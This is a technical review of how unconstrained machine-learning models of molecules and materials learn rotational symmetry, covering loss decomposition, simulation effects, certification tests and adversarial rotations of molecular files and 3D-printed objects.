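Some interatomic potentials compute an energy from the distances between atoms and differentiate it to get the forces. This guarantees that when the molecule is rotated, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. Other potentials save time by predicting the forces directly, but then the designer has to build the correct rotation of the forces into the network or leave the network to learn it.

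### Why developers went back to unconstrained models

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) notes that equivariant networks, whose outputs rotate exactly with their inputs, can be 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because their code is less optimised, and can be harder to train. Symmetric designs remain relatively uncontroversial for invariant outputs, such as energy, which don't change under rotation, because distances are informative and quick to compute.

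*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) compares VoxMol, an unconstrained network that represents a molecule as a density on a 3D grid, with an equivariant version. VoxMol had 111 million parameters and took two hours for each pass through the training data. The equivariant version had only 0.5 million parameters and took 90 minutes.

*Proteína* (Geffner, Didi and colleagues, 2025) shows what developers hope to gain by leaving out built-in rotational symmetry. It generates protein backbones using a transformer without that symmetry, trained on centred, randomly rotated proteins. The largest version has about 400 million parameters, over five times as many as the earlier generator RFDiffusion, and the system can produce chains of up to 800 amino acids. For 99.0% of one version's backbones, other models could find an amino-acid sequence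 that they predicted would fold into that shape, compared with 97.2% for the best earlier generator tested. These results show that a model can generate good backbones without exact symmetry. But Proteína also had far more training data, so dropping the symmetry may not have caused the improvement.

### Mean, sampled maximum and worst case

Let e(R) be a model's rotational error on one molecule at rotation R. Three summaries of it are easy to confuse:

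$$\mathbb E_R\,[e(R)],\qquad \max_{i\le n}\, e(R_i),\qquad \max_{R\in SO(3)} e(R).$$

The mean error over rotations is the error a chemist can expect when a file stores a molecule in a random orientation. An attacker wants the largest error over all rotations, which can be much larger than the largest error among n sampled rotations. With 30 random rotations, the worst orientation is typically about 44° from the nearest sample, and the chance that any sample lands within 10° of it is below 1%.

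### Splitting the loss

Shen and colleagues asked how much of an unconstrained model's loss comes from imperfect symmetry alone. They applied a random rotation T to the molecule x, ran the model f, and rotated the output back, which gives Z = T⁻¹f(Tx). Z is the same for every T if the model is exactly equivariant; otherwise it varies around μ(x), its average over all rotations.

This average is itself exactly equivariant, even if f is not. For a fixed rotation S,

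$$\mu(Sx)=\mathbb E_T\big[T^{-1}f(TSx)\big]=\mathbb E_U\big[S\,U^{-1}f(Ux)\big]=S\,\mu(x),$$

where U = TS. The middle step works because T⁻¹ = SU⁻¹, and because U is uniformly random whenever T is.

Now let y be the correct output, a list of D numbers, and write the error as Z − y = (Z − μ) + (μ − y). Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(Z − μ)·(μ − y), which averages to zero over T because Z averages to μ. What remains is

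$$\frac1D\,\mathbb E_T\|Z-y\|^2=\frac1D\|\mu-y\|^2+\frac1D\,\mathbb E_T\|Z-\mu\|^2.$$

Averaged over all molecules, the first term on the right is the loss that would remain if the model were replaced by its symmetric average. The second is the loss due to imperfect symmetry. Shen and colleagues report the second term as a percentage of the total loss.

The percentage of the loss due to imperfect symmetry can make the movement look smaller than it is, because it is a ratio of squares. For example, if the right answer is 2.0 and a model predicts 1.0 in half of all orientations and 1.2 in the other half, its average prediction is 1.1. The squared error of that average is 0.81 and the variance across orientations is 0.01, so imperfect symmetry accounts for only 1.2% of the loss. Yet the two predictions differ by 0.2, more than a fifth of the model's typical error. Similarly, a share of 2% means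 that predictions typically differ from their rotational average by √0.02, or 14%, of the root-mean-square error.

### The 2% figure and later training

According to the abstract, this share falls to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. That was an early low point, and the share then rose in all three models, although EScAIP's later fell again.

| Model | Task | Early low point | Later in training |
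|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | forces on the atoms of small molecules | 0.1% | up to 0.3%, then 0.006% at the end |
| Proteína | turning noise into a protein backbone | 2% or less | up to about 6% after 1 million steps |
| VoxMol | removing noise from a molecule on a grid | about 2% | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

Rotational error can make up a rising share of a model's loss even if the model hasn't become less symmetric. VoxMol's rotational error levelled off or kept falling slowly while the rest of its loss fell faster.

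EScAIP's very low final rotational error is weak evidence about unconstrained models in general, because the network is almost equivariant by design. Everything before its last layer is invariant to rotation. That layer multiplies the x, y and z components of the vectors between atoms by three separately learned weightings. If the three were identical, the predicted forces would rotate exactly with the molecule, so training only has to make them agree. During training, the disagreement between the weightings had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the rotational error.

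Proteína has no such structure, so it is the more informative case. It works in stages from pure noise (t = 0) to a finished backbone (t = 1), and rotational error made up 0.04% of its loss at t = 0, about 6% at t = 0.9 and 3% at t = 0.99. These percentages probably make the model look better than it is, because Shen and colleagues compare the rotational error with the total loss. Part of that loss would remain even for a perfect model, since the same noisy input can come from many different proteins.

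To avoid distorting the grid, the VoxMol test used only 16 rotations that map a cube onto itself, each made of quarter turns. Its figures therefore provide no evidence about a molecule tilted by 45°.

The models may learn the symmetry so early because the rotational part of the loss is easier to minimize by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues measured how steeply each part of the loss curves as the network's parameters change. They then compared the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, which is lower when a loss is easier for gradient descent. After 500 steps, the ratio for the rotational part was about 1,000 times lower than for the rest in EScAIP, 100 times lower in Proteína and 10 times lower in VoxMol. They calculated these ratios from a small subset of each network's parameters, so this explanation is plausible but incomplete.

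The early drop appeared even with a set of 500 molecules, in EScAIP's fourth pass through the data. With 500 or 5,000 molecules, though, the rotational error grew again as training went on, whereas with larger sets it declined in the long run. A model trained on a small set of computationally demanding calculations may therefore need another rotation test at the end of training, even if it passed one early on.

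Five to ten rotations per molecule were enough for a stable estimate of the share. In one check on Proteína, ten rotations estimated a share of 4% to within about 0.15 percentage points.

Averaging a trained model's outputs over N random rotations divides the rotational part of its loss by N. Ten rotations would cut Proteína's 6% to about 0.6%, but would require ten times as much computation.

### Chemical shieldings, atom by atom

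Many interatomic potentials compute a molecule's energy by adding up one contribution per atom, so a small error in the total can hide larger errors in the contributions. If a rotation changes three contributions by +2, −1 and −1, the energy doesn't change. With 125 atoms and independent errors of equal size, the error in the total is only about 11 times the error of one atom.

Some predictions are not added into a total, so their errors cannot cancel there. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the electrons around each nucleus partly shield it from a magnetic field. The amount of shielding, in parts per million (ppm), depends on the atom's surroundings, so chemists identify a crystal's structure by comparing measurements with predictions for candidate structures. Kellner, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning model for chemical shieldings in molecular organic solids*, built ShiftML3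 to make these predictions. It averages the outputs of eight unconstrained networks trained on randomly rotated and inverted crystals.

Its predecessor, ShiftML2, was exactly invariant. The new model halved the typical error for carbon, from 4.63 to 2.32 ppm, measured against quantum-mechanical calculations. It was also trained on many more atoms, so the gain doesn't come only from giving up exact symmetry.

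Kellner and colleagues measured how much predictions change under rotation by applying 30 random rotations to each of 1,254 test crystals. For every atom, they recorded the standard deviation of the predicted average shielding, which rotation should not change. All values in the table are in ppm.

| Element | ShiftML3's typical error | One network: mean deviation | One network: most sensitive atom | ShiftML3: mean deviation | ShiftML3: most sensitive atom |
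|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.78 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Carbon | 2.32 | 1.19 | 7.13 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Nitrogen | 10.41 | 2.57 | 23.49 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| Oxygen | 11.45 | 3.98 | 43.35 | 0.45 | 2.22 |

For ShiftML3, the mean deviations are small compared with the model's typical error. The columns for the most sensitive atom give the standard deviation of its prediction over the 30 rotations, not the largest change. If the 30 values follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest typically lie about four standard deviations apart. For the most sensitive hydrogen atom, that is roughly 0.9 ppm, or twice the model's typical error. Searching more rotations could widen this gap but not narrow it.

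The mean deviations in the table are 7 to 9 times smaller with eight networks than with one, a surprisingly large improvement. Averaging eight independent errors of equal size would typically reduce the error only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Either the networks' errors systematically offset one another, which random training gives no obvious reason to expect, or the two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The ShiftML3 columns matter more because they describe the model that chemists use.

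Rotation has little effect on the error calculated over a whole structure. The root-mean-square error across all the hydrogen atoms in a crystal varied by 0.0065 ppm on average and by 0.0271 ppm at most. Choosing between candidate crystals relies on this kind of combined error, so it is much safer than relying on the predicted value for one atom.

For most elements, the eight networks' predictions also differed more from one another for atoms whose predictions were sensitive to rotation. ShiftML3 reports this spread as an uncertainty, which can help users spot some of the affected atoms without a rotation test.

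### Accurate on labels, inconsistent under rotation

A model with a low error on ordinary test molecules can still give inconsistent predictions when a molecule is rotated. Nowara and colleagues trained VoxMol to predict asphericity, which is close to 0 for a ball-shaped molecule and rises as the molecule becomes more rod-like. They measured the mean difference between its predictions and the true values, and then between its predictions for rotated copies of the same molecule.

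The version with the most accurate predictions was among the least consistent under rotation. It was trained without rotations but with an additional denoising task, and its mean error was 0.035, compared with 0.046 for the same network trained on rotated molecules. However, its predictions for rotated copies of a molecule differed by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.019 for the network trained with rotations. Nowara and colleagues describe the network trained without rotations as the worst performer, which is right about consistency but wrong about accuracy in this setting.

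Model size had little effect here. A version with 7 million parameters, also trained on rotated molecules and with the denoising task, had a mean error of 0.047, and its predictions differed by 0.025 between rotated copies of a molecule.

Generating molecules was harder. Nowara and colleagues started VoxMol from 100 known molecules, either in a fixed orientation or turned in steps of 90°, and produced 5,000 new molecules in each condition. With the full network, 72% of the new molecules were chemically stable when the starting molecules were fixed and 71% when they were rotated. The share fell from 66% to 61% for the network trained without rotations, and from 53% to 49% for the 7-million-parameter one. The equivariant version stayed at 41%, which may be low because that network is much smaller. Generation repeats the denoising step many times, so small inconsistencies can build up, but these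 differences are small compared with the variation between starting molecules.

VoxMol also doesn't appear to represent rotated copies of a molecule as the same object. Shen and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between its internal representations of rotated copies of one molecule, barely above the 0.58 between different molecules. The network seems to have learned to compute the same answer in different ways for different orientations. It may have learned some orientations less well than others, but an average over quarter turns can't show whether it has.

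### Averaging and alignment

*Rotational Sampling* (Jin, 2025) compares two remedies for rotational error in a model that adds a PointNet to a molecular network. With the plain PointNet, the mean rotational error was 15.39 and the maximum was 22.15 over repeated tests. Averaging the PointNet's features over 16 sampled rotations lowered these to 6.93 and 8.81. Also aligning each molecule by its PCA axes lowered both to 0.00.

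The figures have no units, so only their ratios mean much. Jin estimates that the error remaining after averaging over k rotations shrinks roughly as 1/√k. For 16 rotations that would be a factor of 4, but the observed factor is 2.2, so averaging evidently only partly corrects the error. The zeros for alignment look decisive for typical molecules, but a test on those can miss symmetric molecules whose PCA poses jump, as methane's did in the LexiCan experiments.

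When Jin aligned molecules before training, the model usually predicted their properties less accurately than when it trained on varied rotations (augmentation) and received aligned molecules only at test time. The second approach reduced accuracy only slightly compared with no alignment.

### Uncertainty that has to turn too

Some potentials predict how uncertain each force is, so chemists can decide which configurations to recalculate with a slower, more reliable method. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, point out that this uncertainty must also rotate with the molecule. They describe it by a covariance matrix Σ, which must become RΣRᵀ when the molecule is rotated by R.

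An earlier potential, eIP, predicts a separate variance for each coordinate axis, and this can't satisfy the rule. Suppose a force in the plane has variance 4 along x and 1 along y. After a 45° turn, the correct matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

A model that predicts only one variance per axis cannot represent the off-diagonal 1.5. The new potential, e²IP, predicts a symmetric matrix S that rotates with the molecule, then takes its matrix exponential. Because exp(RSRᵀ) = R exp(S) Rᵀ for any rotation R, the result also rotates with the molecule, and it is always a valid covariance.

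Wang and colleagues randomly rotated each configuration of a double-walled carbon nanotube once. They ranked the predictions by uncertainty and by actual error, and measured how much the correlation between the two rankings changed. With all the training data, the change was 0.077 for eIP, 0.043 for a version of the new potential without the symmetric construction, and 0.006 for e²IP. With 30% of the data, the changes were 0.086, 0.075 and 0.047, respectively.

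The order of the three supports the symmetric design, but the size of the changes is puzzling. If the forces and their uncertainties both rotate exactly with the molecule, only rounding errors should change either ranking, and these are far too small to produce 0.047. Wang and colleagues suggest that details such as the choice of neighbouring atoms make the model depend slightly on orientation, yet they also report that it is equivariant to numerical precision. An ensemble of five networks shifted by 0.140, even though its members apparently share the same equivariant core and should pass the test too. Until someone finds the cause, the experiment can't cleanly separate the benefit of the new covariance from the effect of a problem elsewhere in the program.

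### From sensitivity to an attack

These tests show that learned symmetry is imperfect, noticeably so for some atoms. None of them searches for the most damaging rotation, so they don't measure how often an attacker could turn a correct molecular prediction into a wrong one. Certified force predictions cover every rotation, but only for a model that is already exactly equivariant.

A small change in a prediction can change a decision when two options are close. In a hypothetical example, a chemist compares predictions for two candidate crystals with an NMR measurement and keeps the candidate with the smaller mismatch. Candidate A has a mismatch of 0.480 ppm and candidate B has 0.500 ppm, so the chemist keeps A. If rotating A's file raises its mismatch by 0.025 ppm, to 0.505 ppm, the chemist keeps B instead. This assumed increase is slightly smaller than the largest variation that Kellner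 and colleagues measured over a whole structure.

A classifier might label a molecule toxic when its score exceeds 0.5. A rotation can change that label only if it moves the score by more than the score's distance from 0.5. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no rotation moves any of them by more than 0.005, at most 1% of molecules can change label. If many molecules score near 0.5, the share could be much higher. An attack's success rate therefore depends on where the scores lie as well as on how far rotation moves them. With the same even spread, about one molecule in five million could change label in a model that is exactly invariant except for rounding.

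ShiftML3 takes about 0.23 seconds for an average test crystal on a consumer graphics card, so a direct search could try 1,000 rotations in under four minutes. The search could maximise the change in one atom's shielding, or in the mismatch between a structure and its measurement. Nobody would notice the manipulation from the file, because files store molecules in arbitrary orientations.

Other molecular tasks require care in choosing what to rotate. A docking model predicts how a drug molecule sits in a protein. Rotating the two together should rotate the predicted pose with them, while rotating only the drug's starting pose should leave the prediction unchanged. A folding model that receives only an amino-acid sequence has no input pose to attack, although some such models build the structure from random noise, which does have an orientation.

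## Molecular simulations: what small symmetry errors do over time

A molecular dynamics simulation moves every atom a tiny step using the forces from a potential, recomputes the forces, and repeats. At half a femtosecond per step, one nanosecond takes two million steps. A rotational error that hardly matters in a single prediction could build up over such a run, or it could average out as the molecules tumble. Most of the evidence concerns one unconstrained network, the Point Edge Transformer (PET), and comes from the laboratory in Lausanne that developed it.

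### How a wrong energy becomes a false torque

Turning a molecule by a small angle δ about an axis n (a vector of length 1) moves the atom at position r_i by δ n × r_i. If the forces F_i are the negative gradient of the energy E, the energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{d\delta}=-\sum_i F_i\cdot(n\times r_i)=-\,n\cdot\sum_i r_i\times F_i=-\,n\cdot\tau,$$

where τ is the net torque on the molecule. The energy of an isolated molecule is the same in every orientation, so the left side is zero for every axis and there is no torque. A model whose energy varies with orientation produces a false torque, as if a weak external field were acting on the molecule. Torque is the rate of change of angular momentum, so the angular momentum drifts when it should stay constant.

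Suppose a model adds a false energy of ε cos 2θ to a rod-shaped molecule lying at an angle θ to the x-axis, with ε = 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt). This creates a false torque of 2ε sin 2θ, which pushes the rod towards the y-axis. The torque is zero when the rod lies along the x- or y-axis and reaches 2 meV per radian at 45°.

A simulation with a false torque can still conserve its total energy, because the forces remain the gradient of a single energy function. Checking for energy drift, a common test, therefore doesn't reveal the torque.

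Potentials that predict forces directly can also produce a net torque on a molecule, even when they pass every rotation test. For example, a model might push three different atoms in a triangle so that A moves towards B, B towards C and C towards A. These forces rotate exactly with the molecule, but they would spin it faster and faster, and no energy function could produce them. To guarantee zero torque, a model has to derive its forces from an invariant energy.

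### Water as a test case

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, trained PET on 1,593 configurations of liquid water, randomly rotating each one on every pass through the data. PET works with the vectors between neighbouring atoms, so shifting the whole system doesn't change its output. Reordering the atoms doesn't change it either, but the network has to learn rotational symmetry from the data. To measure its rotational error, the researchers compared each prediction with an average over 150 rotations and inversions.

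| Structures | Mean rotational error in total energy (meV) | Mean rotational error in forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 64 molecules each | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Simulated liquid, 512 molecules | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Simulated lone molecule | 2.7 | 12.0 |

On the test set, PET's mean errors against the quantum-mechanical reference were 74 meV for energies and 17 meV/Å for forces, so the rotational errors were about a tenth as large. The energy errors in the table are hard to compare with one another because errors from different molecules partly cancel. The force errors can be compared, and the lone molecule's was ten times that of the simulated liquid. The lone molecule was a deliberately extreme test, since the training data contained no isolated molecules.

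With no thermostat, the lone molecule's angular momentum precessed, changing direction while its size stayed almost constant, because the false torque acted nearly at right angles to it. The simulation was otherwise stable for several nanoseconds. With a thermostat set to 300 K, the molecule pointed in some directions slightly more often than in others. Thermal energy at 300 K is about 26 meV, so a false energy difference of 2.7 meV would make one orientation about 11% more likely than another.

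These effects disappeared in a one-nanosecond simulation of 512 molecules. The molecules had almost no preferred direction. Averaging PET's predictions over 36 rotations and inversions did not measurably change the spacing of the molecules or how fast they diffused and tumbled.

The researchers ran a stricter test of small energy differences on nine ice crystals that differed in how their hydrogen atoms were arranged. The energies of such arrangements can differ by only 0.3 meV per molecule, but PET's rotational error in the relative energies was smaller still, at about 0.02 meV per molecule. Averaging over rotations moved the relaxed atoms by about 0.001 Å. Because PET leaves out long-range electrostatic forces, this test of rotational error can't show which arrangement is most stable in real ice.

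Langer and colleagues nevertheless warn that "no amount of testing can guarantee" the absence of "corner cases, or adversarial examples" where a model's predictions are grossly unphysical. They call the lone molecule's precession a clear but perhaps contrived example.

The liquid results are also far from a worst-case test, because a tumbling molecule passes through both good and bad orientations and the researchers measured averages over the whole run. An attacker who only rotated the starting file would probably achieve little, since the molecules soon lose their initial orientation. Molecules in a crystal keep their orientation, so a rotational error can keep pushing in the same direction.

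### Averaging, random turns and exact symmetrization

One remedy is to average the model f over a fixed grid of rotations R_k:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_k w_k\, f(R_k x),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

For forces, each output has to be rotated back before averaging. Langer and colleagues used grids of 18, 36, 75 and 150 operations, with inversions included in the grids of 36 and 150. The grid of 36 reduced the rotational error in the forces at least tenfold. But a finite grid can't make the average exactly invariant, and the lone molecule still precessed, although far more slowly.

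Using the grid of 36 at every step would make a simulation take 36 times as much computation. The rotational error changes slowly as the atoms move, so the researchers used plain PET for each step and applied the averaged forces only at every tenth step. Ten steps then take 46 evaluations instead of 360, which is 4.6 times as many as plain PET.

A faster method applies a new random rotation to the whole system before each force calculation and rotates the forces back afterwards. This adds almost no computation, but the energy function now changes slightly from step to step, so the simulation no longer conserves energy exactly. In the liquid-water test, a gentle thermostat compensated for the resulting noise and kept the average temperature within 0.2 K of its target. A uniformly random rotation applied after any fixed rotation is still uniformly random, so the choice of starting orientation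 makes no difference on average, although individual steps can still use a bad orientation.

Exact symmetrization removes the error in exact arithmetic. An earlier method by Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti attaches several sets of axes to each atom's neighbourhood, runs the model once in each set, and takes a weighted average. The axes turn with the atoms, so rotation has no effect. The weights keep the result from jumping as the atoms move, and Dym and colleagues weight their poses for the same reason.

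PET poses a difficulty because its atoms exchange information, and neighbouring atoms would have different axes. One option is to treat everything that influences an atom as a single neighbourhood. The water model has four layers, each reaching 4 Å, so this neighbourhood could extend to 16 Å and have 64 times the volume of a single layer's. The other option is to redesign how the atoms exchange information, which would produce a different model.

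### Crystals that lose their symmetry

Unconstrained potentials have since become much larger. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) trained a PET with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials. Its F1 score for identifying stable materials was 0.924 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the best of the other models listed. The PET score includes averaging over rotations, which significantly affected only the accuracy of relaxed structures.

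They estimate that a network can learn rotation from about 20,000 orientations. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with about 4π·4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000 patches 0.1 Å wide. But this counts only the directions in which that atom can lie. The structure can also spin about each direction, and covering those turns at the same spacing multiplies the number by about 250, to five million. They call a million shifted copies impractical in the same discussion, so PET's success depends on generalising between orientations rather than seeing them all.

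The titanium experiment is the clearest case of a small rotational error changing the outcome. One crystal form of titanium, body-centred cubic, is unstable in calculations that ignore temperature, but its symmetry makes the forces on its atoms zero and the stress equal in all directions. An exactly equivariant model therefore leaves the crystal as it is, despite the instability. PET predicted slightly unequal stresses, and the crystal collapsed into a form close to face-centred cubic. Averaging over rotations and inversions delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

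Bigi and colleagues consider this behaviour benign and possibly useful, since it lets a search escape from unstable structures. That is reasonable when the goal is to find a stable crystal, but the behaviour is less helpful when a chemist wants to study the symmetric form, or when software chooses its next calculation by detecting the crystal's symmetry. When the correct symmetry is known, researchers can remove the force components that break it. Relaxing the same crystal from many starting orientations would show whether an attacker could choose the final structure.

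Large changes are much less common than small ones. The researchers relaxed 256,963 structures and checked which ones kept their original symmetry.

| How PET obtained the forces | Symmetry kept, 0.01 Å tolerance | Symmetry kept, 0.1 Å tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| From the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Directly | 16% | 81% |

When forces were predicted directly, most of the apparent losses were distortions too small to detect at the looser tolerance. Averaging over rotations and inversions raised the figure from 16% to 77%.

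### Where rotational errors are largest

Rotational error depends on what the model predicts. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compared a PET model's rotational error with its total error on varied materials. The median ratio of rotational to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses. Energies are easier because they stay the same when the structure rotates, whereas forces and stresses must rotate with it.

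A network can also have a low rotational error because it has learned nothing. In another experiment, Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a part of the electron density that varies very finely with direction. The network predicted values close to zero for every molecule, which lowered its rotational error because zero is the same in every orientation. It learned the task only after the researchers gave it inputs with finer angular detail.

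Rotational errors also cluster where a model is unreliable for other reasons. Domina and colleagues tested a point-cloud network that labels particle tracks in a neutrino detector. The network had trained on random rotations and usually gave the same labels when they rotated the tracks. The few points whose labels changed were mostly in fine structures that the network already classified poorly.

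Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in molecular spectra in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*. They used PET to predict how strongly 7,184 molecules absorb or scatter light at each vibration frequency, and scored how well each spectrum matched a quantum-mechanical one, from 0 to 1. The average scores were above 0.99. The Raman spectrum most sensitive to orientation was that of 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, whose score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 over a grid of 760 rotations and inversions.

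This grid is the closest these studies come to searching for a bad orientation, and it showed a large effect. But the researchers chose molecules for it after screening spectra that scored below 0.98 in their original orientation, so they might have missed a molecule that scored well only because of that orientation.

Averaging the tetrafluoroaniline spectrum over all orientations did not bring it closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the broken symmetry probably results from poorly learned chemistry and does not itself cause the bad spectra. In 105 of 126 badly predicted Raman spectra, the worst-predicted strong peak was among the three peaks most sensitive to orientation, compared with 57 expected by chance. Rotating a molecule a few times is therefore useful for flagging doubtful predictions, even where averaging can't correct them.

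Larger networks had smaller rotational errors. Ensembles did too, with the error falling as 1/√N for N networks. The reduction listed for ShiftML3's eight networks was much larger than 1/√N would give, so it seems even more likely to reflect a mismatch between two sets of figures.

Electron densities remain the hardest case. For their more finely varying components, the rotational error was at least half the error left after averaging over orientations. In the most accurate density models, rotating a molecule changed its calculated dipole moment by up to about half the model's typical error.

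### Errors that exact symmetry would not remove

A potential can be almost perfect on its test set and still produce the wrong simulation, for reasons unrelated to rotation. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove this for energy and force errors of any kind in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*. "Unconstrained" has a broader meaning in their title than in the PET papers, because their main theorems place no restrictions on the model's architecture, and rotational symmetry is only one possible restriction.

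One theorem constructs a model with a false energy well in a region that real systems almost never visit. In a system of 100 atoms, such a region might have a true probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the model's energy there is too low by twice the thermal energy per atom, or 200 thermal energies in total, the region's weight grows by a factor of e²⁰⁰, and a long simulation would spend nearly all its time there. But the well adds about 10⁻⁴¹ thermal energies to the model's average error, so no test set would reveal it.

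Two other theorems concern simulations in which the model has the right long-run behaviour, but false wells trap the atoms for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. This can happen even if the model fits every training example exactly and the simulation starts from one of them.

An appendix extends the false-well result to models whose energy is exactly invariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Under stated assumptions, small errors per atom can still add up to a completely wrong equilibrium in a large system. Exact symmetry rules out wells that exist in only one orientation, but wells for a wrong shape can remain. Rotation itself appears only in a remark that models that predict forces directly can suffer rotational drift.

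The paper also gives a guarantee that we can apply to rotational error. If two energy functions never differ by more than δ, the probabilities they assign to any event at equilibrium differ by at most 1 − e^(−2δ/kT), where kT is the thermal energy. The rotational errors, 2.7 meV for the lone water molecule and 8.0 meV for the simulated liquid, are averages, so they don't prove a limit. If they were maximums, the limits would be 19 and 46 percentage points, and the second would be too loose to explain why the liquid behaved so well.

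Ananth and Yue stress that their results are worst cases and don't imply that any particular potential fails. Nobody knows how often ordinary training creates wells like these.

### Eight rotations of a 13-atom cluster

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) offers a quick check in place of a long simulation. Its suite runs a potential through 14 tests whose correct results follow from physics, so it needs no quantum-mechanical calculations. The suite tests samples, so its "certification" is not a proof over a range of rotations.

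The rotation test works as follows.

1. It computes the energy and forces of a 13-atom cluster cut from an element's crystal.
2. It turns the cluster about its centre of mass by eight random rotations and recomputes both each time.
3. It averages the change in energy and the departure of the forces from turning with the cluster.
4. The potential passes if the two averages are below 0.005 eV and 0.005 eV/Å.

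The suite also gives a score of e^(−(a+b)), where a and b are the two averages in units of 0.001. This score is much stricter than the pass mark, since a potential just inside both limits would score about e⁻¹⁰, which rounds to 0.000. A potential with errors as large as PET's on the water test set would score below 0.001 and narrowly fail the energy limit, although PET's simulations of liquid water showed no measurable harm.

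A score near zero is therefore clear evidence of imperfect symmetry but weak evidence of a bad simulation. Among 64 potentials, with scores averaged over ten elements, the MACE models scored 1.000 and the PET, ORB and AllScAIP models scored close to 0. The two versions of MatterSim, which works with invariant quantities, scored 0.90 and 0.82. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic may explain part of why they fell short of 1, but several other 32-bit models scored above 0.99.

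The scores also show that a model can do well on rotational symmetry and poorly on the consistency of its forces with its energy, or the reverse. One eSEN model that predicts forces directly scored 0.93 for rotation but only 0.01 on a test of whether its forces match the slope of its energy. The largest PET scored 0.000 for rotation and 0.997 for consistency.

To check that the rotation test can catch a fault, Hänseroth and Dreßler built a deliberately wrong potential. They started from a simple formula for argon, which is exactly invariant, and added the term

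$$c\sum_i (r_i\cdot n)^2,$$

where n is a fixed direction in the laboratory. The argon cluster spreads equally in all directions, so this sum is the same however the cluster turns, and the change in energy was zero to within rounding. The added force on each atom, −2c(r_i·n)n, always points along n, so it can't turn with the cluster. The average force discrepancy was 0.21 eV/Å, more than 40 times the limit, and the potential failed. A test that checked only energies would have passed it. So would a test for false torque, since the energy of this cluster doesn't vary with rotation.

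This fault is easy to find because it affects the forces in almost every orientation. Testing eight rotations is much less likely to reveal a rare fault, and would miss one that affects 5% of orientations 66% of the time, even if the potential were badly wrong in those orientations. Averaging the errors can also hide a fault that the test does detect. An energy error of 0.035 eV in one rotation and none in the other seven averages 0.0044 eV, which passes, although 0.035 eV exceeds the thermal energy at room temperature.

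Narrow faults may be uncommon. Domina and colleagues found that the unwanted parts of PET's predictions mostly vary slowly with direction, and eight rotations are enough to estimate the typical size of such errors fairly well. But that finding is an average over 150 structures, and an attacker could exploit a single exception.

The choice of structure may matter more than the number of rotations. PET's force error was ten times larger for a lone water molecule than for liquid water, so a result for a small cluster of one element may not carry over to a protein or an alloy. The rotation test also omits reflections, which the suite checks separately using the stress on one low-symmetry crystal.

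Testing 1,000 rotations instead of eight for each of the ten elements would add only about 10,000 evaluations to a run that already takes 35,000 to 42,000. Reporting the largest error as well as the average would show when one orientation is much worse than the rest. For potentials that derive forces from an energy, the false torque also gives a search direction without extra computation, because turning the cluster about the torque's axis changes the energy fastest. Random starting orientations would still be necessary, since the search can stop at a local maximum.

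## Trials with physical objects, robots and poisoned training data

Attacks on ModelNet40 rotate clean digital models, but scanners and cameras that capture real objects add noise and miss hidden surfaces. Few experiments outside clean test sets isolate the effect of rotation. The main physical trial also bent the objects, and the main robot study moved a simulated camera. Experiments with poisoned training data use rotation alone, but the attacker chooses the rotation before the model is trained.

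### Printed objects with bent surfaces

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, altered digital objects to fool PointNet, 3D-printed them, and scanned the prints. They note that they use "isometric" in a different sense from Zhao and colleagues. Their alterations nearly preserve lengths measured along a surface, not straight-line distances through space. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is isometric in this sense because the paper doesn't stretch, but no rotation or reflection could turn the sheet into a tube.

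The attack moves the corners of a mesh, a surface built from triangles, until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class. To keep the result natural, it penalises changes in the Gaussian curvature at each corner v:

$$K(v)=\frac{2\pi-\sum_i\theta_i(v)}{A(v)}.$$

The θ_i are the angles at v of the triangles that meet there, and A(v) is the area around v. On a flat sheet the angles add up to 2π, so K is zero. Equal curvature doesn't guarantee equal lengths, since a flat sheet stretched to twice its size still has zero curvature. The penalty therefore favours smooth changes but doesn't ensure that the surface stretches only slightly.

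A scanner may see the print in any pose, so the bent shape has to work in many of them. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), minimises the average loss over random rotations. Miao and colleagues' method, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), uses the worst rotations it can find:

$$\min_{M}\;\max_{T^*\subset T}\;\mathbb E_{t\in T^*}\big[L(t(S(M)),\,y^*)\big].$$

M is the bent mesh, S(M) is a point cloud sampled from it, T is the set of allowed transformations, and y\* is the class the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the classifier outputs y\*, and the full objective adds the penalty on shape. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which models the loss from earlier trials, to pick promising starting rotations, then refines each with gradient steps. It keeps several rotations because the loss has many local maxima.

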